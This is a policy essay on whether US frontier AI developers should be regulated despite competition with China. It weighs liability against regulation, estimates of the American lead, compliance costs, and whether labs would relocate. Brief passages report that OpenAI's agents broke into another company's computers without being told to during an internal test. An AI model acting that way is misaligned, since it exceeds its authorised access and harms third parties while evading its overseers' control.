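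Informal government pressure fills some of the gaps. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a voluntary government review of new models, backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Developers who expect that threat will probably cooperate, so pressure can work before a model is released. But such pressure is hard to predict or appeal. In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for frontier models and chose not to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

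Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off orders to use. An administration that wants light regulation can therefore end up intervening abruptly.

### Should developers answer for safety themselves?

Several senior Republicans replied to Amodei in September that the companies should deal with the problem. Sacks told CBS News that safe products were the developers' job. Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-regulate" and could slow down without the government telling them to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). A week later Bessent said that companies that warned of catastrophe "can slow down any time they want to" and that the government would not become a "liability shield"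 for them.

Their position is better than simply trusting the companies. Developers know more about their models than any agency does, so there is good reason to hold them liable for mistakes. Official approval can weaken the incentive to be careful that liability creates. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits by injured patients. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over an approved drug. The effect therefore depends on how Congress writes the law, and Congress could require tests while keeping companies fully liable. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes roughly this. It would require government testing of the most capable models, let developers decide whether to release them, and rule out blanket protection from lawsuits.

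Johnson and Sacks also want more than self-regulation. On the same day, Johnson said that independent auditors and transparency were needed. Sacks told Bloomberg that transparency and auditing standards were a good idea if the auditors were truly independent, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). Illinois has already enacted something close to this.

AI companies do sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily. Kahn reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold while it added safety controls. No regulator required these steps, but OpenAI took them only after the break-in, and it alone decided when it had done enough.

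Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that the threat of lawsuits has the advantage over regulation when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and that it costs less to administer because courts act only when something goes wrong. Regulation has the advantage when the harm could exceed what a company can pay, or when the company might escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI developers do understand the risks better than regulators, which favors liability, but the worst accidents could cause far more harm than any company could pay for, which favors regulation.

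Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, a little more than the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May, and one of its models has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most its $1 trillion value, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. If it cares only about money, it will spend up to $10 billion to remove the danger, even though spending $100 billion would still be worthwhile for everyone else.

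The gap is even wider when the cause of harm is hard to prove. Someone planning a cyberattack might use several models and delete the records, or run an open-weight model that leaves its developer with no records. If victims could prove the cause in only one case out of five, the company's expected loss would fall to $2 billion.

Sacks's argument is stronger for a $50 billion accident with a clear cause. The same company could pay in full, and it would have a strong reason to prevent the accident. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe. That would help with dangers that cause small accidents first, but not with a first accident that left nobody to sue. A jury would also have to put a price on a disaster that did not happen.

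Competition weakens liability too. A company that delays a model loses customers immediately, while a lawsuit may come years later or never. If a rival releases a similar model the following month, the public gains only a month of safety from the delay. Sacks advised the developers simply to agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Yet he also accused them of wanting an antitrust waiver so that they could "form a cartel". Any developer can still stop on its own, but it would lose customers to the others.

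The competitive argument also applies to companies. Anyone who doubts that China would match an American pause should also doubt that OpenAI would match a pause by Anthropic. An important difference is that Congress can bind both companies with one law, while nobody can do that to both countries.

### Ownership, control and location

"American-owned" is also an imprecise description, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have foreign investors. By the end of 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank held about 11% of OpenAI. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, had bought a stake in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a large investment in Anthropic in September 2025. None of these stakes gives a foreign government the right to run the developer or take its models, so ownership is a poor guide to who makes the decisions.

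Anthropic separates ownership from control even further. Under the structure in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, ordinary shareholders get almost no control. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), a trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects most of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. An American pension fund could own a large part of Anthropic and still be unable to force or prevent a delay in releasing a model. This could make restraint easier, since impatient investors can't overrule the founders, but it could also protect a reckless decision. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Amodei said in 2025 he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making these choices.

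An American-owned AI company can also have its staff or computers in another country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British law covers its staff and offices. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a data center in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The US government has leverage over the project because the advanced chips need American export licenses. But once the chips are there, the Emirati government controls the land, the electricity supply and the police.

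No owner can recall open weights after release. Export rules generally exclude published software, so a letter like the one to Anthropic could not have taken OpenAI's gpt-oss models back from people who had downloaded them.

### What other industries did

The history of drug regulation shows what can happen when a government relies on punishing a domestic company after it causes harm. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No federal law required the company to test the medicine for safety. Officials could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied it contained alcohol. The company paid a fine of about $26,000. The next year Congress required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

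Banking is closer to AI in how failure spreads. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Their owners lost money, but so did depositors and businesses that had no say in how the banks were run. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, and examiners now inspect insured banks, including American-owned ones, while they are still solvent.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying too much on a trusted national company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China's regulator grounded the plane two days before the FAA did. Boeing later agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, so American law could penalize the company, but it had not prevented the second crash.

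In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes regulating AI on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of a model that failed. Sacks called a regulator of this kind "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and said it would handicap the United States against China. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, but the comparison is weak because restaurants don't compete with foreign rivals for military advantage. He has a better example in the Cold War, which the United States won while strictly regulating nuclear material.

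Sacks could point to the internet instead. In 1996 Congress protected websites from much of the liability for what their users posted, and American companies came to dominate the industry. Light regulation did not obviously hold them back, and may have helped. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without being told to, which a website in the 1990s could not do.

The comparison with aircraft is also weak, because engineers can load a wing until it breaks and compare the result with a known standard, while nobody has an equivalent test showing that an AI model will stay under control. An AI regulator might therefore approve dangerous models or delay safe ones. New drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, by Amodei's figures, and no American lead would last that long. The other industries give a good reason not to treat domestic ownership as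 a substitute for rules, but they are a much weaker guide to the downsides of AI rules.

### Why American ownership could make rules more useful

American ownership also supports the case for regulation. Because the leading developers are American, Congress can set rules for most frontier AI development. It can demand the developers' internal test results, protect employees who report problems, and inspect the computers used to train models.

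The same rule removes more danger in a country where the industry is concentrated. Suppose a rule cuts the danger from every developer it covers by a fifth. It removes 16% of the total danger if those developers account for 80% of it, but only 4% if they account for 20%. Most of this advantage comes from control and location rather than ownership, since American law would also bind a Japanese-owned laboratory in California.

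An American rule will cover less of the problem if foreign developers catch up or open-weight models become good enough for most dangerous uses, which is a reason to act sooner. But Amodei thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, because nobody knew what form they would take. He now believes the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

Because people around the world use American companies' models, mistakes in regulating them also do more harm. After the June order, the British government began studying what its economy would lose without American models. A badly designed American license could hold back hospitals and software companies in dozens of countries. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for rules that Congress could easily correct, such as reporting duties.

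## How large is the American lead, and what would rules take from it?

A rule that delays American developers by two months matters much more if their lead is three months than if it is a year. Estimates from 2026 put the lead at about two to nine months, and most of that range comes from differences in what the estimates compare.

### How people measure the lead

One of the shorter estimates, about three months, comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On December 3, Raschka compared the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first publicly sold closed model to score as high on a general index of ability. That was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

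These numbers depend on the date chosen. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because the model didn't change. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access since October 23, and counting from then gives 52 days. He also reports that on a second index from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, Kimi beat Fable 5.1 by two points and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5. Averaging over many months reduces this noise. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, on its own general index.

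The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are further behind at hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The lag was six to seven months as of October, but four to five as of GLM-5.3's release in August. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar range for GLM-5.2 in June, with a lag of four months on narrow hacking tasks and seven on long simulated attacks. AISI had earlier measured gaps of six to ten months, so the American lead in hacking may be shrinking.

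One impressive result can make the American lead look smaller than other measures suggest. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the lead. The model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Raschka's method puts the model 95 days behind at its release. In the British and American hacking test that summer, it got about halfway through an attack that the best American models nearly finished.

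The longest measured lag for a single model comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and calculates the chance that the model solves the task as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. It fits these values to all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 came out close to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

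On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked only two months behind. The choice of tests matters because models get similar scores on easy ones. DeepSeek V4 got 97% on one mathematics contest, and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which partly answers the doubts about its neutrality.

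*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern. It puts open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its answers by accident, so private tests probably better show how a model handles new work. Sacks's June estimate of six to nine months, reported by Moriarty, is close to CAISI's figure and two or three times Raschka's.

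Unreleased models could move the figure in either direction. Raschka points out that American developers may have reached a given score with a private model long before a public model did, so the real lead could be longer. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves. If so, a comparison that includes only their open-weight models overstates the American lead. For released models, six months is a reasonable middle figure, though three or eight months is also plausible.

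### The gap in computing

The American advantage in computing is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much heat the cooling units on four buildings could remove, and from that estimated that the computers could draw 286 megawatts of power. They then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

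The three buildings already running probably hold the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The top of the range is about 12%. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

The United States also has a large lead in national figures, which are a broader measure than a single site. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

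The American advantage of about seven to one in chips has produced a lead of only months in models. This may be partly because each extra chip adds less than the one before, or because Chinese engineers use theirs more efficiently. It is also partly because Chinese developers get much of what they need from American ones.

### How a follower depends on the leader

Distillation is the most direct form of help. A company opens thousands of accounts under false names to collect training material from an American model. It doesn't have to discover how to produce good answers, and it saves much of the cost of building its own training data. Anthropic calls this industrial espionage and quotes Chinese sources who describe it as a shortcut that the industry relies on. Anthropic's own models are being copied, so it has a reason to emphasize how much copying matters.

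Followers also learn from what the leader publishes, and sometimes just from seeing that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, but everyone could see that the approach worked. DeepSeek reached a similar level with its R1 model in January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's count. DeepSeek then published its method, which American companies could study.

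The remaining help is hardware. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that estimates this rented capacity at about one million H100 equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site and nearly equal to that of Colossus 2.

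Slowing American developers would partly slow Chinese ones that rely on distillation, because nobody can copy the answers of a model that doesn't exist. But the effect would come late, since a company six months behind would still have six months of American progress to copy. Chinese researchers also make discoveries of their own. And if American developers bought fewer chips, Chinese developers could rent more of them, unless export controls prevented it.

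Nobody knows how heavily Chinese developers depend on American chips and models. The best test so far began in November 2026, when Washington and the American developers moved against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at the same time (Parekh, 2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*). Parekh pictures the American lead growing to nine months, from between three and six. If the lead grows that much in 2027 while these restrictions hold, Chinese developers were depending heavily on American technology. If it hardly moves, the claim that an American slowdown would also slow China becomes much harder to defend.

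### What regulation costs innovators

American developers already have to follow some of the rules that critics warn would hurt their competitiveness, including California's SB 53. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and apply to anyone who sells such a model there. A developer has to document the model, summarize its training data and adopt a copyright policy. For the most capable models, it must also assess serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

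There are few good figures for the cost of complying with AI rules. The best-known European estimate, from the Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act, put it at €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk AI system costing about €170,000. That estimate covers products such as hiring software and predates the duties for general-purpose models, so it doesn't help much here.

As a deliberately high guess, suppose California's and Europe's rules together kept 200 people at Anthropic busy all year, at $500,000 each. That would cost $100 million, or about 0.15% of the company's annualized revenue in August. If the company's progress slowed by the same percentage, two years of compliance would set it back by about a day. The delay could be longer if the work fell on a few leading researchers, because their time is much harder to replace than money.

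If the rules were slowing developers down a lot, progress should also have slowed, but so far it hasn't. Bogaart and colleagues report that in November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's general index, scoring above the earlier trend. The rules could still be slowing developers down if something else, such as AI's growing role in research, is speeding them up by more.

Economists have better evidence on other kinds of regulation. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French companies. Many French labor rules start to apply when a company reaches 50 employees, which gives a company with 49 a reason to stay small. The share of companies that innovated dropped sharply just below the threshold, as we would expect if the rules discourage innovation. When demand for their products rose, companies just below the threshold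 also increased their patenting less than others did.

The economists then used a model to estimate that the rules worked like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced innovation across the whole economy by 5% to 6%. Almost all of the loss was in minor improvements. Companies near the threshold were about as likely as others to produce radical inventions, perhaps because only a big success made it worth growing past 50 employees.

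This is good evidence that regulation can unintentionally reduce innovation. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google, which are far above any threshold in the state laws and would have to give up most of their revenue to get below one. French labor rules also raise the cost of every additional worker, while a duty to publish a safety framework costs about the same however many people a developer employs. The evidence applies better to a start-up approaching the revenue threshold in New York's law.

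In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that European privacy law had a much larger effect. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. But most app makers are tiny, and a legal bill that would close one of them would make no difference to a frontier developer. The finding is a good reason to exempt small companies from AI rules, as California and New York do for their strictest requirements.

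Neither study covers licensing, compulsory testing or a halt. Those rules would mainly take time from the American lead, and how much would depend on their design and on what foreign competitors do in the meantime.

### A worked example of pace

Suppose the lead is six months and new rules slow American progress by 20% for two years. In those 24 months, American developers would make the progress that would have taken 19.2 months at the old pace. The remaining lead would depend on how much China slows down.

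| China's pace | American progress | Chinese progress | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.2 months | 24 months | 1.2 months |
| Down 10% | 19.2 months | 21.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Down 20% | 19.2 months | 19.2 months | 6 months |

In general, the lead shrinks by the length of the period multiplied by the difference between the two slowdowns. If China didn't slow down at all, it would catch up after 30 months. That also depends on the starting lead. With Raschka's three months and no Chinese slowdown, China would be 1.8 months ahead at the end of the two years. With CAISI's eight months, the Americans would still lead by 3.2 months.

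Supporters of the competitive argument can fairly point to the first row. Reaching the third would take a lot of dependence, since China would have to slow by a full percentage point for every point of American slowdown. But 20% is a very large effect for a rule to have, equivalent to stopping all American development for almost five months out of 24. If rules reduced progress by as much as French labor law reduced innovation, the lead would fall from six months to about 4.6, even with China at full speed.

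A required test before each release, by contrast, would shorten the lead only once. Suppose every new American model has to spend two months with government testers before its release. The first model arrives two months late, and the lead in released models falls from six months to four. Each later model is also delayed by two months, so the interval between models doesn't change and the lead stays at four months, whether the rule lasts two years or ten. China might gain less than two months, because it would also have to wait two more months before it could distill each model.

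A rule requiring tests before release would cause little delay only if developers kept working during the tests. If they waited for approval before training the next model, or if the testers fell further behind with each release, the delays would add up. But letting developers keep working also limits what the rule can do, because they could still run a dangerous model internally, as in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

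The example assumes a steady pace, which may not last if AI speeds up its own development, as Amodei says it has begun to do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found mixed evidence of such a speedup in a 2026 report. On Anthropic's own benchmarks, its recent models appeared to have moved onto a faster trend, while Epoch's benchmarks showed no acceleration as of August. If progress does speed up, a country that slows down alone would lose more ground, and the loss could compound. Slowing down would also be more useful, because people would otherwise have less time to notice and fix problems.

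### Paying for caution with a longer lead

By the same arithmetic, the United States could also slow China down and use some of the extra lead for safety. If export controls cut Chinese progress by 20%, American rules could cut domestic progress by 20% without changing the lead.

Anthropic argues in its 2028 paper that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, closing off access to foreign data centers, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and punishing distillation. In the example, widening the lead from six months to 12 over two years requires Chinese progress to slow by a quarter. Reaching 24 months requires it to slow by three quarters, unless American progress also speeds up. A 12-month lead seems possible if Chinese developers depend on American chips and models as much as Anthropic says. A 24-month lead would require nearly everything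 to go right, including enforcement, which has often failed before.

Anthropic wants a long American lead partly for safety reasons. It argues that when two countries are nearly level, companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. In the paper, Anthropic does not promise to use a longer lead to slow down, and the proposed measures would also hold back its foreign competitors.

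IFP connects the lead to caution more explicitly. It responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP wants the government to define in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. A company that crossed that line would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safety work or to useful applications of existing models. Tighter export controls would give the government more time to prepare, and IFP also wants talks with China.

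A longer lead leaves more time for caution, but a government that regards any loss of ground as unacceptable could have a two-year lead and still refuse to give up two months of it for safety. Anyone who thinks the lead is too precious to risk on safety rules should also care a great deal about chip exports to China. Yet in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Large sales of such chips could do far more to close the gap than a law that makes developers publish safety reports.

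The main objection to export controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually leave Washington with less influence. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 for this reason. He also wants to sell chips to China, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. A Chinese company that can't count on getting Nvidia's chips has a strong incentive to buy Huawei's and help improve them. Huawei presented a faster schedule for its future chips in September 2026.

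Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency years before the controls began. This only partly answers the objection, because the controls gave private Chinese companies their own reason to pursue self-sufficiency. The better answer is that the effort is still far from succeeding. China can't buy the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips around the world because it can't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Somala and Bye expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030 but think the company is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia while the controls last.

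How much the objection matters therefore depends on when AI becomes most dangerous. If that happens before 2030, the controls will probably have given the United States useful time before Chinese chipmakers can replace what they lost. If it takes until the 2040s, the United States may have given up its influence over Chinese computing long before needing it.

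## Would strict American rules move AI development abroad?

Calculations of the American lead assume that developers stay in the United States and work more slowly. Critics of strict rules often predict that developers would leave instead. "Moving abroad" can mean that a company relocates, that it stays but puts its next investment in another country, that its researchers emigrate, or that its customers switch to a foreign product. Many customers are already switching, but no frontier developer has left the United States.

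### What would have to move

A trained model is easy to move, since a trillion parameters fit on a single hard drive. The few hundred people who know how to train the next model could also move abroad quickly. If developers needed only the model and these people, they could relocate easily, and critics would be right to worry that strict American rules would drive them abroad.

Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, so a developer that left would have to compete for capacity elsewhere or build its own. A one-gigawatt data center costs tens of billions of dollars. The Gulf states have the money and electricity, but the chips would need American export licenses, which the US government could refuse to a company that was leaving to avoid its laws. Britain and Japan can buy chips more freely, but their electricity is expensive.

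The US government could also try to stop the company from taking its models abroad. The government would have a stronger legal case than it had for the June order against Anthropic, because sending the parameters themselves to Abu Dhabi would be much closer to an ordinary export.

Changing the company's legal nationality is hard too. If an American company reincorporates abroad and its old shareholders keep at least 80% of the new parent, the US government still taxes it as American. The president can block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds. A complete relocation is therefore the least plausible of the four movements.

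New investment could move abroad much more easily, since nobody has to leave. American developers already build data centers in other countries to get power, money and customers. A national halt on data center construction would give them a strong reason to build more there, while a duty to publish a safety framework would give them almost none. Over ten years, repeated decisions to build abroad could move much of the industry without any company announcing a departure. This is the best argument that strict rules would push development abroad, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe the data centers a company would have built under different rules.

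Researchers could also leave, and many have another country to go to. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. But a rule would have to make their work much worse to outweigh the pay and computing power available in the United States. Immigration policy affects them more directly. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists, and no AI safety law does anything comparable. The July letter from frontier companies' employees about pacing automated research suggests that some researchers might even prefer a stricter country.

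### Where a rule applies

If Congress required a license to train any very large model in the United States, a developer could train the model in Norway and sell it to Americans the next day. The United States would lose a data center without becoming safer.

Congress could instead regulate American companies wherever they operate, as it has done for bribery since the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. A developer could not escape such a law by moving its computers abroad; it would have to stop being an American company. A rule for all AI sold in the United States would be even harder to avoid, because a developer could escape it only by giving up its American customers.

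Few companies would leave the American market to avoid a modest rule. Suppose half of Anthropic's $65 billion in annualized revenue comes from the United States. Leaving would cost it $32.5 billion a year in sales. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, the loss would be more than 30 times the earlier, deliberately high guess of $100 million for its compliance costs. The comparison changes if the rule requires a license that the government might refuse. A company that expects a refusal would lose most of the market anyway, so it has much less reason to stay.

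A market-access rule also would not cover a developer that trained a dangerous model abroad and used it only for its own research, because the rule applies only when someone sells a model. Congress could close part of this gap by requiring developers to act safely everywhere as a condition of selling anything in the United States, but American inspectors would still struggle to check what developers did abroad.

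### What AI companies threatened, and what they did

The best-known warning that strict rules would drive AI developers away was about a California bill. In 2024 the state's legislature debated SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. OpenAI (2024) wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that it would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The company also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that developers would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians.

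Wiener called this a "tired argument". Fortune (2024) reported that the bill would have applied to any company that served Californians, wherever it was based. His reply is a good answer to the threat to incorporate elsewhere, but it doesn't address the threat to withhold models, which a market-access rule makes more likely.

In its letter, OpenAI asked for federal rules in place of state ones, though people sometimes cite the letter as evidence against regulation in general. OpenAI also argued that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China. Anyone who cites the letter to show that American rules would drive developers out of the country has to explain that argument.

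Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody learned whether the engineers would have left. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* cites unnamed sources who said OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices because of the uncertainty. If so, the pause was short, because the company leased another large building in the city before the end of the year.

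A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the transparency law now in force. Since then, no frontier developer has announced that it is leaving California because of the law, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Moving to Texas is far easier than moving to another country, so this is some evidence that a similar federal law would not drive AI companies out of the United States. It is weak evidence about stricter rules, because SB 53 is much less strict than SB 1047, Anthropic had endorsed it, and a developer could not have escaped it by moving to Texas. OpenAI had a separate reason to stay, because it promised California's attorney general during its October 2025 restructuring that it would.

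Companies sometimes move over a dispute with a state government. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021, after Elon Musk fought California officials over pandemic closures. Two years later it opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, because the engineers were still in California.

OpenAI made a similar threat in Europe and then withdrew it. In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act, but would stop operating there if it could not. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. That September OpenAI announced an office in Dublin, and it has sold its products in Europe ever since.

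Despite the reversal, OpenAI may have been prepared to leave under the version of the law it feared. It had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose models as automatically "high risk", a category with heavy duties, and the final law did not treat them that way. But a company may also threaten to leave without intending to, because lawmakers may soften the rule in response. Companies' statements before a vote are therefore a poor guide to what they will do afterward.

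Developers have more often kept products out of Europe than left it. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones, and Meta's AI assistant reached Europe about a year and a half after its American release. In 2024, Meta's license for Llama 3.2 denied companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that handle images. Privacy and competition law caused most of these delays and restrictions, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect.

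In each case, Europeans waited and the developers stayed where they were. The American equivalent would be a model that people in London could use several months before people in New York. That delay would reduce sales and annoy voters, but it wouldn't move the research abroad. Developers would also be more reluctant to delay a release in the United States, where they have more to lose.

### The company that did leave

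The clearest case of an AI company leaving its home country is the Chinese start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and in April 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. Within months its founders set up a holding company in the Cayman Islands and moved the headquarters to Singapore. Before the move it had 120 staff, including 40 core engineers, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). It dismissed most of its Chinese employees outside that core group and blocked users in China. In December Meta bought the company for about $2 billion.

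Accounts differ on why Manus moved from China to Singapore. KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* cites reports that Manus mainly wanted to escape tightening Chinese regulation. The Internet Governance Project's *Identity engineering* (2026) puts more weight on American restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI companies, and on Manus's need for American models such as Claude. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, adds that a Singaporean company might have found it easier to get Nvidia chips.

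The timing supports the American explanation, since the restructuring came soon after Benchmark's investment. Chinese rules may still have contributed, and they would also give a company a reason to block Chinese users. Either way, Manus shows that strict rules can make a company leave. But it left to get closer to American money, models and chips, which American developers already have. Manus was also unusually easy to move, because it built its product on other companies' models and had no giant data centers of its own.

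Beijing objected to the departure and barred the two founders from leaving China, according to a *Financial Times* report that Gordon cites. On April 27, 2026, China's main planning agency ordered Meta and Manus to undo the purchase. The order was one sentence long and gave no explanation, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The law firm says this was the first time China had reversed a completed deal under its 2021 rules on foreign investment and national security. By August Meta was preparing to unwind the deal fully, and Manus told its users it was returning to independent operation (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)).

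China then made it harder for other companies to leave, with new rules on outbound investment that took effect on July 1. According to Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026), the rules treat sending engineers abroad as a possible export of technology that may need approval, even without a transfer contract. Regulators can fine violators up to 1% of the investment and force them to sell assets. They can also review several steps together, so a company may not avoid the rules by moving its staff first and raising foreign money later. Semafor's *China tightens controls on outbound investment* notes that Beijing is also reportedly restricting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek.

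These measures stopped a sale, but the order did not make Manus return to China. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* quotes the consultant Duncan Clark, who told CNBC that the lesson was "If you start in China, you stay in China." Gordon expects some founders to respond by setting up abroad from the beginning, so a government that stops existing companies from leaving can lose future ones.

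The United States has similar power over deals and chips, but much less over people. American courts would be very unlikely to let the government stop researchers from leaving the country because they know how to train a model. But the government can restrict what they do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and many of those doing this work stopped almost immediately.

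### Factories, stem cells and crops

Economists have studied the same fear about pollution for decades. The pollution haven hypothesis is that strict environmental rules push dirty industries into countries with looser ones. Rema Hanna tested it in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), using data on American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The Clean Air Act amendments burdened some companies much more than others, so she could compare them while accounting for differences between companies and trends in each industry. The rules led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

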